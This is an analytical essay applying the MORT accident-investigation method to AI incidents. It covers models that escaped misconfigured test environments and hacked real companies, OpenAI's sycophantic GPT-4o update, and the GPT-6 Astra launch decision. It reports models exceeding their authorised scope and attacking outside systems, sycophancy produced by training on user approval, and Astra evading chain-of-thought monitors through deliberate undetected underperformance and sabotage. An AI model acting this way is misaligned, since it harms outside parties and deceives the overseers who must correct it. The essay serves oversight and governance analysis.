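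OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August. Irregular had told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had also reached the internet during a test, which OpenAI attributed to "a testing-environment misconfiguration". A day later, a Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* assigned blame more directly, citing "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". Irregular replied, in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

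Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test in May, as Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed this to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quoted Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes", where "they" refers to the partner.

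In its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular called the internet access unintentional. It blamed "human oversight" for a fictional company name that matched a real web domain, which led some models to mistake the real company for their target. Its engineers usually check for such matches when they design a test, but they missed this one. Irregular also wrote that controlled internet access is sometimes "critical for realistic evaluations". If some of its tests are meant to have internet access and others are not, both companies need a written record of which tests are which.

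Irregular said it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's confirmation came later. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a spokesperson declined to go into details when The Record asked whether the flaw had affected other clients.

### Developer and contractor

The statements don't establish what kind of mistake this was. If both companies had agreed that the test would be offline and someone at Irregular left the connection open, it was an error in execution, which an inspection under SD4 should have caught. If they had never agreed on this and each made its own assumption, it was a failure of coordination under SD5. Meta's wording suggests an error in execution, while Anthropic's suggests a failure of coordination. Irregular called the access unintentional but also promised a clearer process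 for agreeing each set-up with customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings". The written specification for the test, if there was one, should settle the question.

Under either explanation, someone at Anthropic should have confirmed what its prompt said about the machines before relying on it, because another company had set them up. Anthropic had also chosen to run the models without their usual safeguards, which made the isolation of the environment more important. Meta's statement identifies where the technical fault lay, but it doesn't show whether anyone at Meta was required to check Irregular's work.

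Both companies also missed the problem while it was happening. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had overlooked and it found only in August. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to step in, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. The Office of Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, since Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

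The transcripts are hard to monitor. Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and that existing monitors also flag the attacks a model is meant to carry out. This is a fair explanation for missing a few lines in a transcript, but it doesn't explain why nobody tested the environment for an outside connection, which can be done without reading transcripts.

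A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that monitoring the network can work better. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. OpenAI reported that this was three days after the evaluation began, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

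Sharing a contractor created another problem. A fault at Irregular could affect four competing developers, none of which could see the others' records, so only Irregular could warn them all. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, which is reasonably quick.

The table below shows ratings for Anthropic and Irregular, the two companies that have published the most about the tests. Red ratings are based on the checks that Anthropic itself said could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

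| Box | Anthropic | Irregular | Public facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD4, inspection of the isolation | Red | Red | Neither company knew that the connection was open |
| SD5, detection of hazards | Red | Red | The incidents went unnoticed for months |
| SD5, coordination | Red | Red | Anthropic cites a misunderstanding; Irregular plans to agree each set-up with customers |
| SD5, authority to stop | Green | Blue | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs; Irregular gives no date for disabling the test |
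| MA2, directives | Blue | Blue | The contract would show which checks the companies had agreed |
| MA2, budget and delays | Blue | Blue | Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation |
| MA2, responsibility and accountability | Blue | Blue | Neither account names the post that had to confirm the isolation |

Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations in its 48-to-72-hour turnaround. If the developers' release dates are the reason for the short turnaround, a finding that Irregular had too little time would also count against the developers' management.

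### The changes announced afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and resumed them under new rules. Tests now run without internet access by default, and this must be verified before every evaluation. The prompt must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), so that a model no longer depends on a possibly false claim about its surroundings. A live monitor must alert a human and end any run that exceeds its scope.

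These rules improve the directives box in MA2. They help less with line responsibility, because Anthropic doesn't state who performs the verification or who at Anthropic sees the result. If the tester both builds and certifies the environment, the check could miss a mistaken assumption. A named Anthropic employee should receive the result of the connection test before the run starts.

More staff would not necessarily have helped. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but by its own account this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* notes that many of the company's safety goals need people in many departments to coordinate. Unless one post is responsible for each such goal, every department can leave the same task to another.

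OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. These are the right items for SD5, but a promise to review them is not yet a directive. Irregular plans to recheck its tests before each run and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular's account had no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria for outsiders to verify them. An analyst using MA2 would raise the same objection, because nobody can hold a manager to a repair without an owner and a deadline.

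### "Not who"

Woodward's demand for named owners seems compatible with the manual's rule that investigators should discuss what failed, "not who". In the case of Irregular's mistake over the company name, an investigator who asked who was at fault would end with the engineer who chose the name. One who asked what failed would find that Irregular did not repeat its name check before each run, and that an open connection made the overlap dangerous. Correcting these problems also protects against the next engineer's mistake. Staff may also be more willing to admit that they left a safeguard off if the investigator isn't looking for someone to punish. Anthropic similarly invoked a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

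The objection is that executives can use the rule to escape responsibility. "Misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" describe events without mentioning anyone who could have prevented them. A report that uses these words could omit an executive's decision to approve the tests without asking for a connection check. Anthropic's formula has the same weakness, because accepting responsibility as a company doesn't identify which managers were responsible.

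Part of the answer is that the rule appears in the manual under supervision, where Knox and Eicher explain that MORT tries to assess how well management supported the supervisor. The MA2 questions then cover higher levels of management. They concern roles, starting with the top individual, so a finding might read "The head of evaluations had no written duty to confirm isolation, and no senior manager had assigned that duty to anyone else." The finding names no one, but colleagues will know who held the posts.

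This answer holds only if the investigator completes MA2. A company investigating itself has a motive to stop at SD5, where the findings concern engineers and team leaders, and outsiders rarely see the documents needed to go further. MA2 also has no box for whether an executive should be fired or sued. A board or a court would have to decide that, under different standards of proof.

In this case an outsider may get to see the documents. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR could therefore ask them who was responsible for confirming that the tests were offline, and which manager would have known if nobody had confirmed it.

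## Judging a launch decision

Anthropic and Irregular started their cyber tests without confirming that the machines were offline. In MORT's terms, the test system was not operationally ready, because its equipment, procedures and people were not all ready to start work. Knox and Eicher cover readiness in SD2, next to the branches for maintenance and supervision. At an AI developer, SD2 matters most for judging the decision to launch a model to the public.

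SD2 deals with the decision, SD1 with the information available to the people who made it, and MA3 with the company's general system for assessing risk. The AI equivalents below are again adaptations.

### The five readiness questions

Under SD2, the analyst asks five questions about how the organisation checked that the system was ready:

- Did anyone specify that a readiness review had to take place?
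- Were the criteria for readiness adequate?
- Did staff follow the required procedure?
- Did the people who made the decision have enough skill and experience?
- Did staff resolve all outstanding items before start-up?

Knox and Eicher leave the detailed criteria to separate manuals. The American nuclear programme still uses readiness reviews, so its later documents are a useful source of criteria. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Achieving Readiness for Nuclear Facilities Operation* (2017) describes a process in which managers define the requirements, gather evidence that the plant meets them, and have that evidence verified. Before their own company's review begins, the managers must also certify in writing that the plant is ready. The department's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order approved that August, requires the final report of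 a review to conclude whether start-up can proceed safely.

An AI developer is unlikely to launch a wholly new model without any review, so whether a review was required matters most for updates. The developer should have a rule stating which changes need a review, and these should include retraining a model and giving it a new tool. The nuclear guidance lets managers scale the work to the complexity and hazards of the plant, and a developer could do the same, provided that it records why an update needs only a light review.

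Launch criteria come mainly from evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as write working code, and safety evaluations measure how often it does something harmful. An evaluation provides a launch criterion only if the developer decided beforehand which result would stop the launch. The analyst should therefore ask for separate lists of the evaluations that can block a launch and those that staff only monitor.

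The analyst judges whether staff followed the procedure by checking that every step took place and covered the same model. Another box in SD2 covers whether the actual equipment matches the latest drawings. The equivalent check for a model is whether reviewers tested the version that users later received, with the same filters and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). If engineers retrained the model after the safety evaluation, the results apply to a different model.

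The decision-makers usually meet for a "go or no-go" decision. They need to understand both the tests and the product's users, and they should not be checking their own work. Under an earlier U.S. Department of Energy order, readiness reviews independently confirm readiness and are not meant to help line managers achieve it. Under this approach, the team that built an update would finish it before other people examined it.

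Outstanding items often come from expert testing, in which experienced staff or outsiders talk to the model at length and report their concerns. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3006-2000* (2000), the responsible official permits start-up when satisfied that all "prestart findings" have been resolved. A developer would need to record each tester's concern as a finding and decide whether it must be resolved before launch. Staff can resolve a finding by correcting the fault or by investigating and showing that the tester was mistaken, but not by outvoting the tester.

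### The information behind the decision

Knox and Eicher write that relevant information often exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. SD1 helps the analyst find where it stopped.

The analyst first examines what was known about the hazard. If it had a known precedent, the analyst asks whether staff applied the existing codes and manuals, had a list of experts to consult, and knew of any unwritten practice that dealt with it. If there was no precedent, the analyst asks whether anyone researched the hazard. For a model launch, precedents include published studies of a fault and the tests that competitors use to detect it.

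The analyst checks both internal and external communication. The developer's researchers may have measured a fault that the launch team has never heard of, and an outside laboratory may have published a test for it.

Monitoring includes inspections, reports of near misses and "error sampling", in which staff use a prepared checklist to look for mistakes. A developer could sample its chatbot's conversations this way before and after a launch. Knox and Eicher also want audits of "upstream" work such as design and training. At an AI developer, these would include audits of how engineers choose the model's training data and goals.

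The organisation also needs triggers for a new hazard analysis. These include planned changes, unplanned changes and new information, such as a research result or a revised standard. For a developer, a new source of training data is a planned change, and several strange emails from users should prompt someone to look for an unplanned change.

The last part of SD1 is an independent audit of the safety system. An audit covers more than a readiness review does. For example, an auditor could count how many of a developer's last twenty launches went ahead over a tester's objection.

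These questions recur under MB2, and MA3 has others about how managers weigh what they learn. In the hazard analysis process (MB3), Knox and Eicher ask whether the company has defined the risks it will tolerate, for both safety and performance, and resolved conflicts between them. A developer that wants a chatbot to be both popular and honest needs to decide in advance what to do when a popular version is less honest.

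Managers should also require staff to present competing solutions. At a go or no-go meeting, the developer can usually do something other than launch or cancel, such as delay, release the model to fewer people, or remove one ingredient and test again. An analyst would check the minutes for these alternatives and the reasons attendees rejected them.

MB3 also has a box for a "dry run" of the equipment and procedures. The nearest equivalent is a staged release, in which a developer gives the model to a small group before everyone else. A plant can rehearse without radioactive material, but the first users of a model are real people whom it can harm, so the developer has to run its safety evaluations before the first stage. It also has to decide what to measure during that stage besides whether people like the product.

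Finally, the design should provide for a safe shutdown in an emergency. For a model, this means a rollback plan stating who can order a return to an earlier version, how long it will take and which version is safe to restore.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

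OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The second account is the main source for what happened inside the launch process.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff spent the next two days watching how people used the model, and by Sunday they could see that its behaviour was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

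The fault arose in training, where OpenAI rates a model's responses and adjusts the model to make the higher-rated kind more likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

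None of this stopped the launch, because most of the evidence available to OpenAI was favourable. Its offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions run without users, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B trials, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users were also more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

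OpenAI's second account says the A/B trials lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, but this only partly describes their weakness. The trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then used their approval to check it. If people enjoy flattery, such a trial will favour the more flattering version.

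Expert testers gave the only known warning. They are experienced designers of OpenAI's models' behaviour, and the company calls their work "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some testers said the update "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They write that the team found the version did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. The channel's messages and a list of who could read them would help settle the question.

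The launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but the process did not yet include their work. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

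The company considered withholding the update because of the testers' remarks but decided to launch it because users had responded well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### The readiness boxes

The top event could read "OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users excessively," which describes a loss to the company's product and reputation. Harm to users would be a more serious top event, but the evidence doesn't connect it closely enough to the update. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the wider pattern spanned the spring and summer, and they don't say how many of these people were using the April version.

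| Box | Public evidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| SD2, review required | OpenAI describes a deployment review for each candidate model | Green |
| SD2, criteria | The review had no evaluation for sycophancy, which the Model Spec discouraged | Red |
| SD2, procedure | Offline evaluations, expert tests and A/B trials took place; the launch record is not public | Blue |
| SD2, skill of the deciders | OpenAI's accounts do not identify them | Blue |
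| SD2, outstanding items | OpenAI launched without resolving the testers' concerns | Red |
| SD1, knowledge | OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" | Green |
| SD1, communication | Accounts differ on whether the testers' warning mentioned sycophancy | Blue |
| SD1, monitoring | Staff recognised the fault within two days of the full release | Green |
| SD1, triggers | OpenAI does not say whether the new reward signal led to a hazard analysis | Blue |
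| MB3, conflicting goals | Concerns about general behaviour did not formally block a launch | Red |
| MB3, rollback | OpenAI restored a version that was also sycophantic | Red |

Of the eleven boxes, four are red, four are blue and three are green. Some of the red boxes are connected, so counting them overstates the number of separate failures. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence against the launch. No rule gave those impressions any weight, so the company could leave them unresolved. An evaluation with a threshold for blocking the launch might have prevented all three problems.

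Internal records could settle all the questions in the blue boxes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update, but that doesn't establish who took part in the decision or what they knew. Minutes of the meeting would also help show whether somebody with the necessary authority had accepted the risk.

The colour for monitoring depends on the top event. Staff found the excessive flattery quickly, so the box is green here. If the top event were harm to users' mental health, the box would be red. Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

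The red rating for the rollback is the most debatable. OpenAI acted fast, and in its first account it described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had written that the last couple of updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The box is red because the criterion used here is that a shutdown should return the system to a safe state. An analyst who asked only whether the rollback reduced the flattery would colour it green.

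### What OpenAI changed

In its first account of GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised better training methods and system prompts, more guardrails, wider user testing before deployment and more evaluations. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this explanation "paper thin". In MORT's terms, OpenAI had explained how the training went wrong but not why the model had passed the launch review.

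In its second account, OpenAI said it would change the review by adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and formally treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on testers' judgement even when A/B trials looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before its release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It now promised to announce such updates and explain their known limitations.

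These changes address the criteria, the outstanding items and the conflict between goals, but are less clear about who decides. OpenAI promised explicit approval of a model's behaviour at each launch but did not say whose job it would be to give it, or whether that person would be independent of the team responsible for ChatGPT's growth.

Later evidence shows that the product improved. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, which assesses media and technology for families, worked with a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 performed significantly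 better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

These tests measured the model's behaviour, which can improve even if a company doesn't change how it decides to launch. The relevant evidence on the launch process would be a case in which OpenAI held back a version that users liked but testers disliked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no such case.

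The pressure behind the April decision reportedly returned. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. With that goal, the people applying OpenAI's new rules again had a reason to favour the more agreeable version, as in April, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI abandoned the rules. An investigator using MB3 would ask whether the company also specified in the memo how much sycophancy it would tolerate to reach that goal.

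### When the accident is the evidence

Knox and Eicher write that an accident is "prima facie evidence that the system was not operationally ready", meaning evidence that is enough to establish the point unless someone rebuts it. The analyst then divides the system into hardware, procedures and personnel, and looks for the part that was not ready.

Without this presumption, OpenAI could have pointed to its good test results and argued that the update was ready. The presumption requires the people who approved a launch to explain why a system that passed its review then failed.

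But using an accident as evidence that a system was unready makes the reasoning circular, because unreadiness then can't independently explain the accident. Investigators who have already decided that the system was unready may keep searching until they find a box to colour red. Judging readiness by outcome can also mislead a developer into treating a launch without complaints as proof that the system was ready. For example, the March version of GPT-4o had been in service for about a month when OpenAI chose to return to it, and it too was sycophantic.

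Criteria fixed before the launch reduce the problem. In its 2017 guidance, the U.S. Department of Energy says that identifying the important performance criteria makes a readiness review less subjective. *Readiness Planning and Achievement* (2007), part of the readiness manual for the Y-12 nuclear plant in Tennessee, covers the prerequisites that staff must complete before a review can begin. With such documents, an investigator can compare a launch with requirements the organisation wrote before it knew the outcome.

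The red verdict on OpenAI's criteria passes this test. On the day before the launch, a reviewer could have listed the behaviours that the Model Spec discouraged, looked for an evaluation of each, and found none for sycophancy. The verdict would have been the same if the update had succeeded.

The verdict on outstanding items is weaker. A developer that withheld every update a tester found "slightly off" might launch very little, and before 24 April a reasonable manager could have trusted the trials instead. The red colour comes from a nuclear standard that OpenAI had not adopted. The verdict would be fairer if OpenAI had already had its own rule, for example that when two testers object independently, the launch must wait until someone has turned their objection into a test. OpenAI's later commitment to block launches on "qualitative signals" doesn't specify how many testers must object or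 how strongly, so the next investigator could face the same difficulty.

Fixed criteria don't entirely remove the circularity. A developer can set criteria that are easy to meet. A launch can also meet sensible criteria and still cause harm. The investigator then has to decide whether the criteria were adequate, and the most obvious reason to say they weren't is the harm itself. Even the Model Spec was chosen as a standard after the event. It contains many principles, and the one about sycophancy stands out because sycophancy is what went wrong.

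A partial remedy is to judge the criteria by what people in the field knew at the time. OpenAI's criteria were still inadequate by that standard, given the 2021 warning and Anthropic's 2022 evaluation. But if nobody had described the fault and no reasonable search would have found it, the analyst should colour the criteria green despite the accident. If the other four readiness questions also have good answers, the accident alone is not enough to colour SD2 red.

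## Deciding whether a risk was accepted or overlooked

In MORT, an analyst moves a risk from oversights and omissions to the R branch, which covers assumed risks, only if it meets several conditions. General approval of a launch meets at most one of them. Even if the minutes of the GPT-4o launch meeting showed that a senior manager had heard the testers' concerns and approved the update anyway, they wouldn't prove that OpenAI had assumed the risk in MORT's sense.

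### The conditions

Knox and Eicher define an assumed risk most fully in a box on delayed repairs in the supervision branch. The risk must have been a specific, named event. Someone must have analysed it, calculated it where possible, evaluated it and then accepted it, while properly using authority delegated by management.

An accepted risk must name an event that an analyst can trace from source to target, such as "A user gets past the model's refusals and obtains a working attack on a hospital's network." "AI could help criminals" is too vague to meet this condition. Without it, a manager could accept "the risks of launching" and later claim to have accepted whatever went wrong.

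The manual doesn't explain how analysing a risk differs from evaluating it. A workable reading is that analysis establishes how the event could happen, and evaluation compares the risk with what the company will tolerate. Under the words "where possible", a company need not calculate a risk that nobody can measure, but the analyst should ask for a written reason for leaving the calculation out.

Knox and Eicher list three kinds of risk that a manager might accept: those tolerably low in frequency or consequence, those that are serious but impossible to eliminate, such as a hurricane, and those that would cost too much to correct when weighed against the consequences. Under MB3, the manual ranks safety solutions in order of preference: design, safety devices, warning devices, human factors review, procedures, personnel and acceptance of the remaining risk. A developer that accepts the risk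 of a test agent attacking outside systems, when it could have run the test on a machine without a network connection, has skipped the first option, design.

The manual doesn't list the documents that would prove each condition, so the table below is an adaptation. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

| Condition | Record that would prove it | What an outsider can usually see |
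|---|---|---|
| Specific, named event | A risk register entry, dated before the decision, that states who could come to harm and how | General descriptions of risks in a system card |
| Analysed | Full test results for the released version, with their known limits | Selected results |
| Calculated where possible | An estimate of likelihood and scale, or a written reason for having none | Success or refusal rates on tests |
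| Evaluated | A comparison with a limit set before the tests | The conclusion, often without the limit |
| Accepted with delegated authority | A signed decision, and the document that gave the signatory this power | A policy that names the post |

An outside analyst can therefore often confirm only the first two conditions and has to mark the rest blue. The risk then stays under oversights and omissions provisionally, because the analyst has not shown that anyone overlooked it.

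### When a repair has to wait

Managers often know about a fault and postpone the repair. According to the manual, any budget-related delay in corrective action becomes an assumed risk "for the present". On its own, this rule would let a company classify neglect as an accepted risk by not paying for repairs.

Two other passages prevent this. In the box on delayed repairs, Knox and Eicher write that whether a decision to delay is an assumed risk depends on the conditions above. Under MA2, a delay counts as an assumed risk if it is a practical need and management knows about it.

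Suppose a developer's output filter works badly in Swahili, and fixing it would take two engineers a month. The head of safety estimates how many dangerous answers could get through, compares that number with the company's limit, and postpones the work until the next quarter. This is an assumed risk if company policy lets the head of safety make that decision. With the same filter and budget, it would be an oversight if the engineers' request for money had instead sat unread in a queue.

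The words "for the present" also imply that the acceptance expires. When the next quarter's budget arrives, someone has to pay for the repair or accept the risk again. Knox and Eicher want the company to keep an up-to-date list of priority problems, so that managers always know which assumed risks are thought to be most significant. An investigator can check a claim of acceptance against that list. If a risk was added only after the accident, it had probably not been accepted.

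### Who may accept which risk

To judge whether someone had authority to accept a risk, the analyst needs to know who granted that authority and what its limits were. The manual's questions about policy (MA1) don't cover risk acceptance, so a useful adaptation is to add a question about whether a written policy states who may accept which risk. If no policy does, the analyst can look for precedent, as the manual suggests for supervisors, but a habit of approving launches is weaker evidence than a written limit.

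OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the gravest risks. Under it, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a launch, including whether to accept any residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

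This part of MA1 is green, since the policy names a post and an advisory group. The group is not very independent, however, because the chief executive or the designee appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. An analyst would also need to see the designation if someone other than the chief executive signed.

The policy covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. An analyst would need other company policies for smaller harms, which include most of those described so far.

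### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the R branch because the company publicly described the danger before the release. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

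OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached this level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

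The top event here is a possible future loss, which could be stated as "Astra breaks into a well-protected system, with or without a user's instructions, and causes severe harm."

| Condition | Public evidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, named event | OpenAI named two: a malicious user carries out attacks with Astra, or the model takes harmful action without authorisation | Green |
| Analysed | OpenAI tested the model's abilities, its refusals and its respect for restrictions | Green |
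| Calculated where possible | The announcements give test results but no probability of severe harm | Blue |
| Evaluated | OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without stating a numerical limit | Blue |
| Accepted with delegated authority | The policy gives the power to the chief executive or a designee; the announcements don't say who used it | Blue |

The tests support a green rating for analysis, though with reservations. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to, while Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of the tests.

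Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company expanded on the limits of the tests and stated that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified how the cheating test related to Astra's training. These points affect how much can be inferred from the zero observed failures, so an investigator would ask whether the person who accepted the risk knew them on 3 September.

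A refusal rate also does not give the probability of harm. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would get through about 36 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's users also face classifiers and account monitoring, so the true figure could be much lower or, for a skilled attacker, higher. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence. An estimate for Astra should therefore exist, so the third row is blue rather than red.

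The same framework commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. If signed and dated, this document could settle the three blue rows. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, described Astra's abilities to reporters, but a public explanation can't replace the document because explaining a risk is different from accepting it.

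### A known weakness and a rule to halt

OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

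OpenAI was still investigating this weakness when it released the model, so the manual's rule on delays applies. The company knew of the weakness, because it published it. The record doesn't show whether anyone accepted this weakness in particular or only the launch as a whole. If they accepted only the launch, the first condition isn't met. OpenAI's case for going ahead was that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a reasonable argument for acceptance, but an analyst would need to find it in a decision made before the launch.

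A further question about authority comes from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

In August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It had also paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back some larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework may have allowed OpenAI to slow development without halting it. On 7 August OpenAI had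 said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and the rule no longer required a halt if the company had already specified the Critical safeguards.

An investigator would ask which version of the framework was in force on each date and when OpenAI adopted its Critical standard. If the halt still applied, the chief executive could not properly accept the risk of continuing without first changing the policy. Until the investigator has those answers, this part of the authority condition also stays blue.

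Acceptance on 3 September also doesn't cover every later use of the model. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day has more opportunities for unauthorised action than a model that only responds to questions. The framework requires a new review of the evidence when a significant change in how people use a model makes the existing reports inapplicable. The appendix shows that OpenAI considered the new product's safety, but the analyst would still look for a separate decision to accept its risks.

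### A declined risk and an unnamed one

OpenAI also declined to accept a risk that month. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The R branch does not include risks that a manager declined to accept. The decision to decline is evidence for MA3, where Knox and Eicher ask whether managers get the information they need to act on an unacceptable residual risk. As reported, test results reached people who could stop a launch, and they stopped it.

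The decision might also help with the blue row on evaluation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had praised that model for staying within authorised scope, among other qualities. If the company set a limit that one model passed and the other failed, an investigator could ask to see it. If staff instead decided after looking at the results, the two launches would show only that OpenAI was more worried the second time.

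Shelving a release removes the risk from public use, but employees may still run the model internally. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. If GPT-6.1 is at that level, OpenAI needs to accept the risk of internal use separately.

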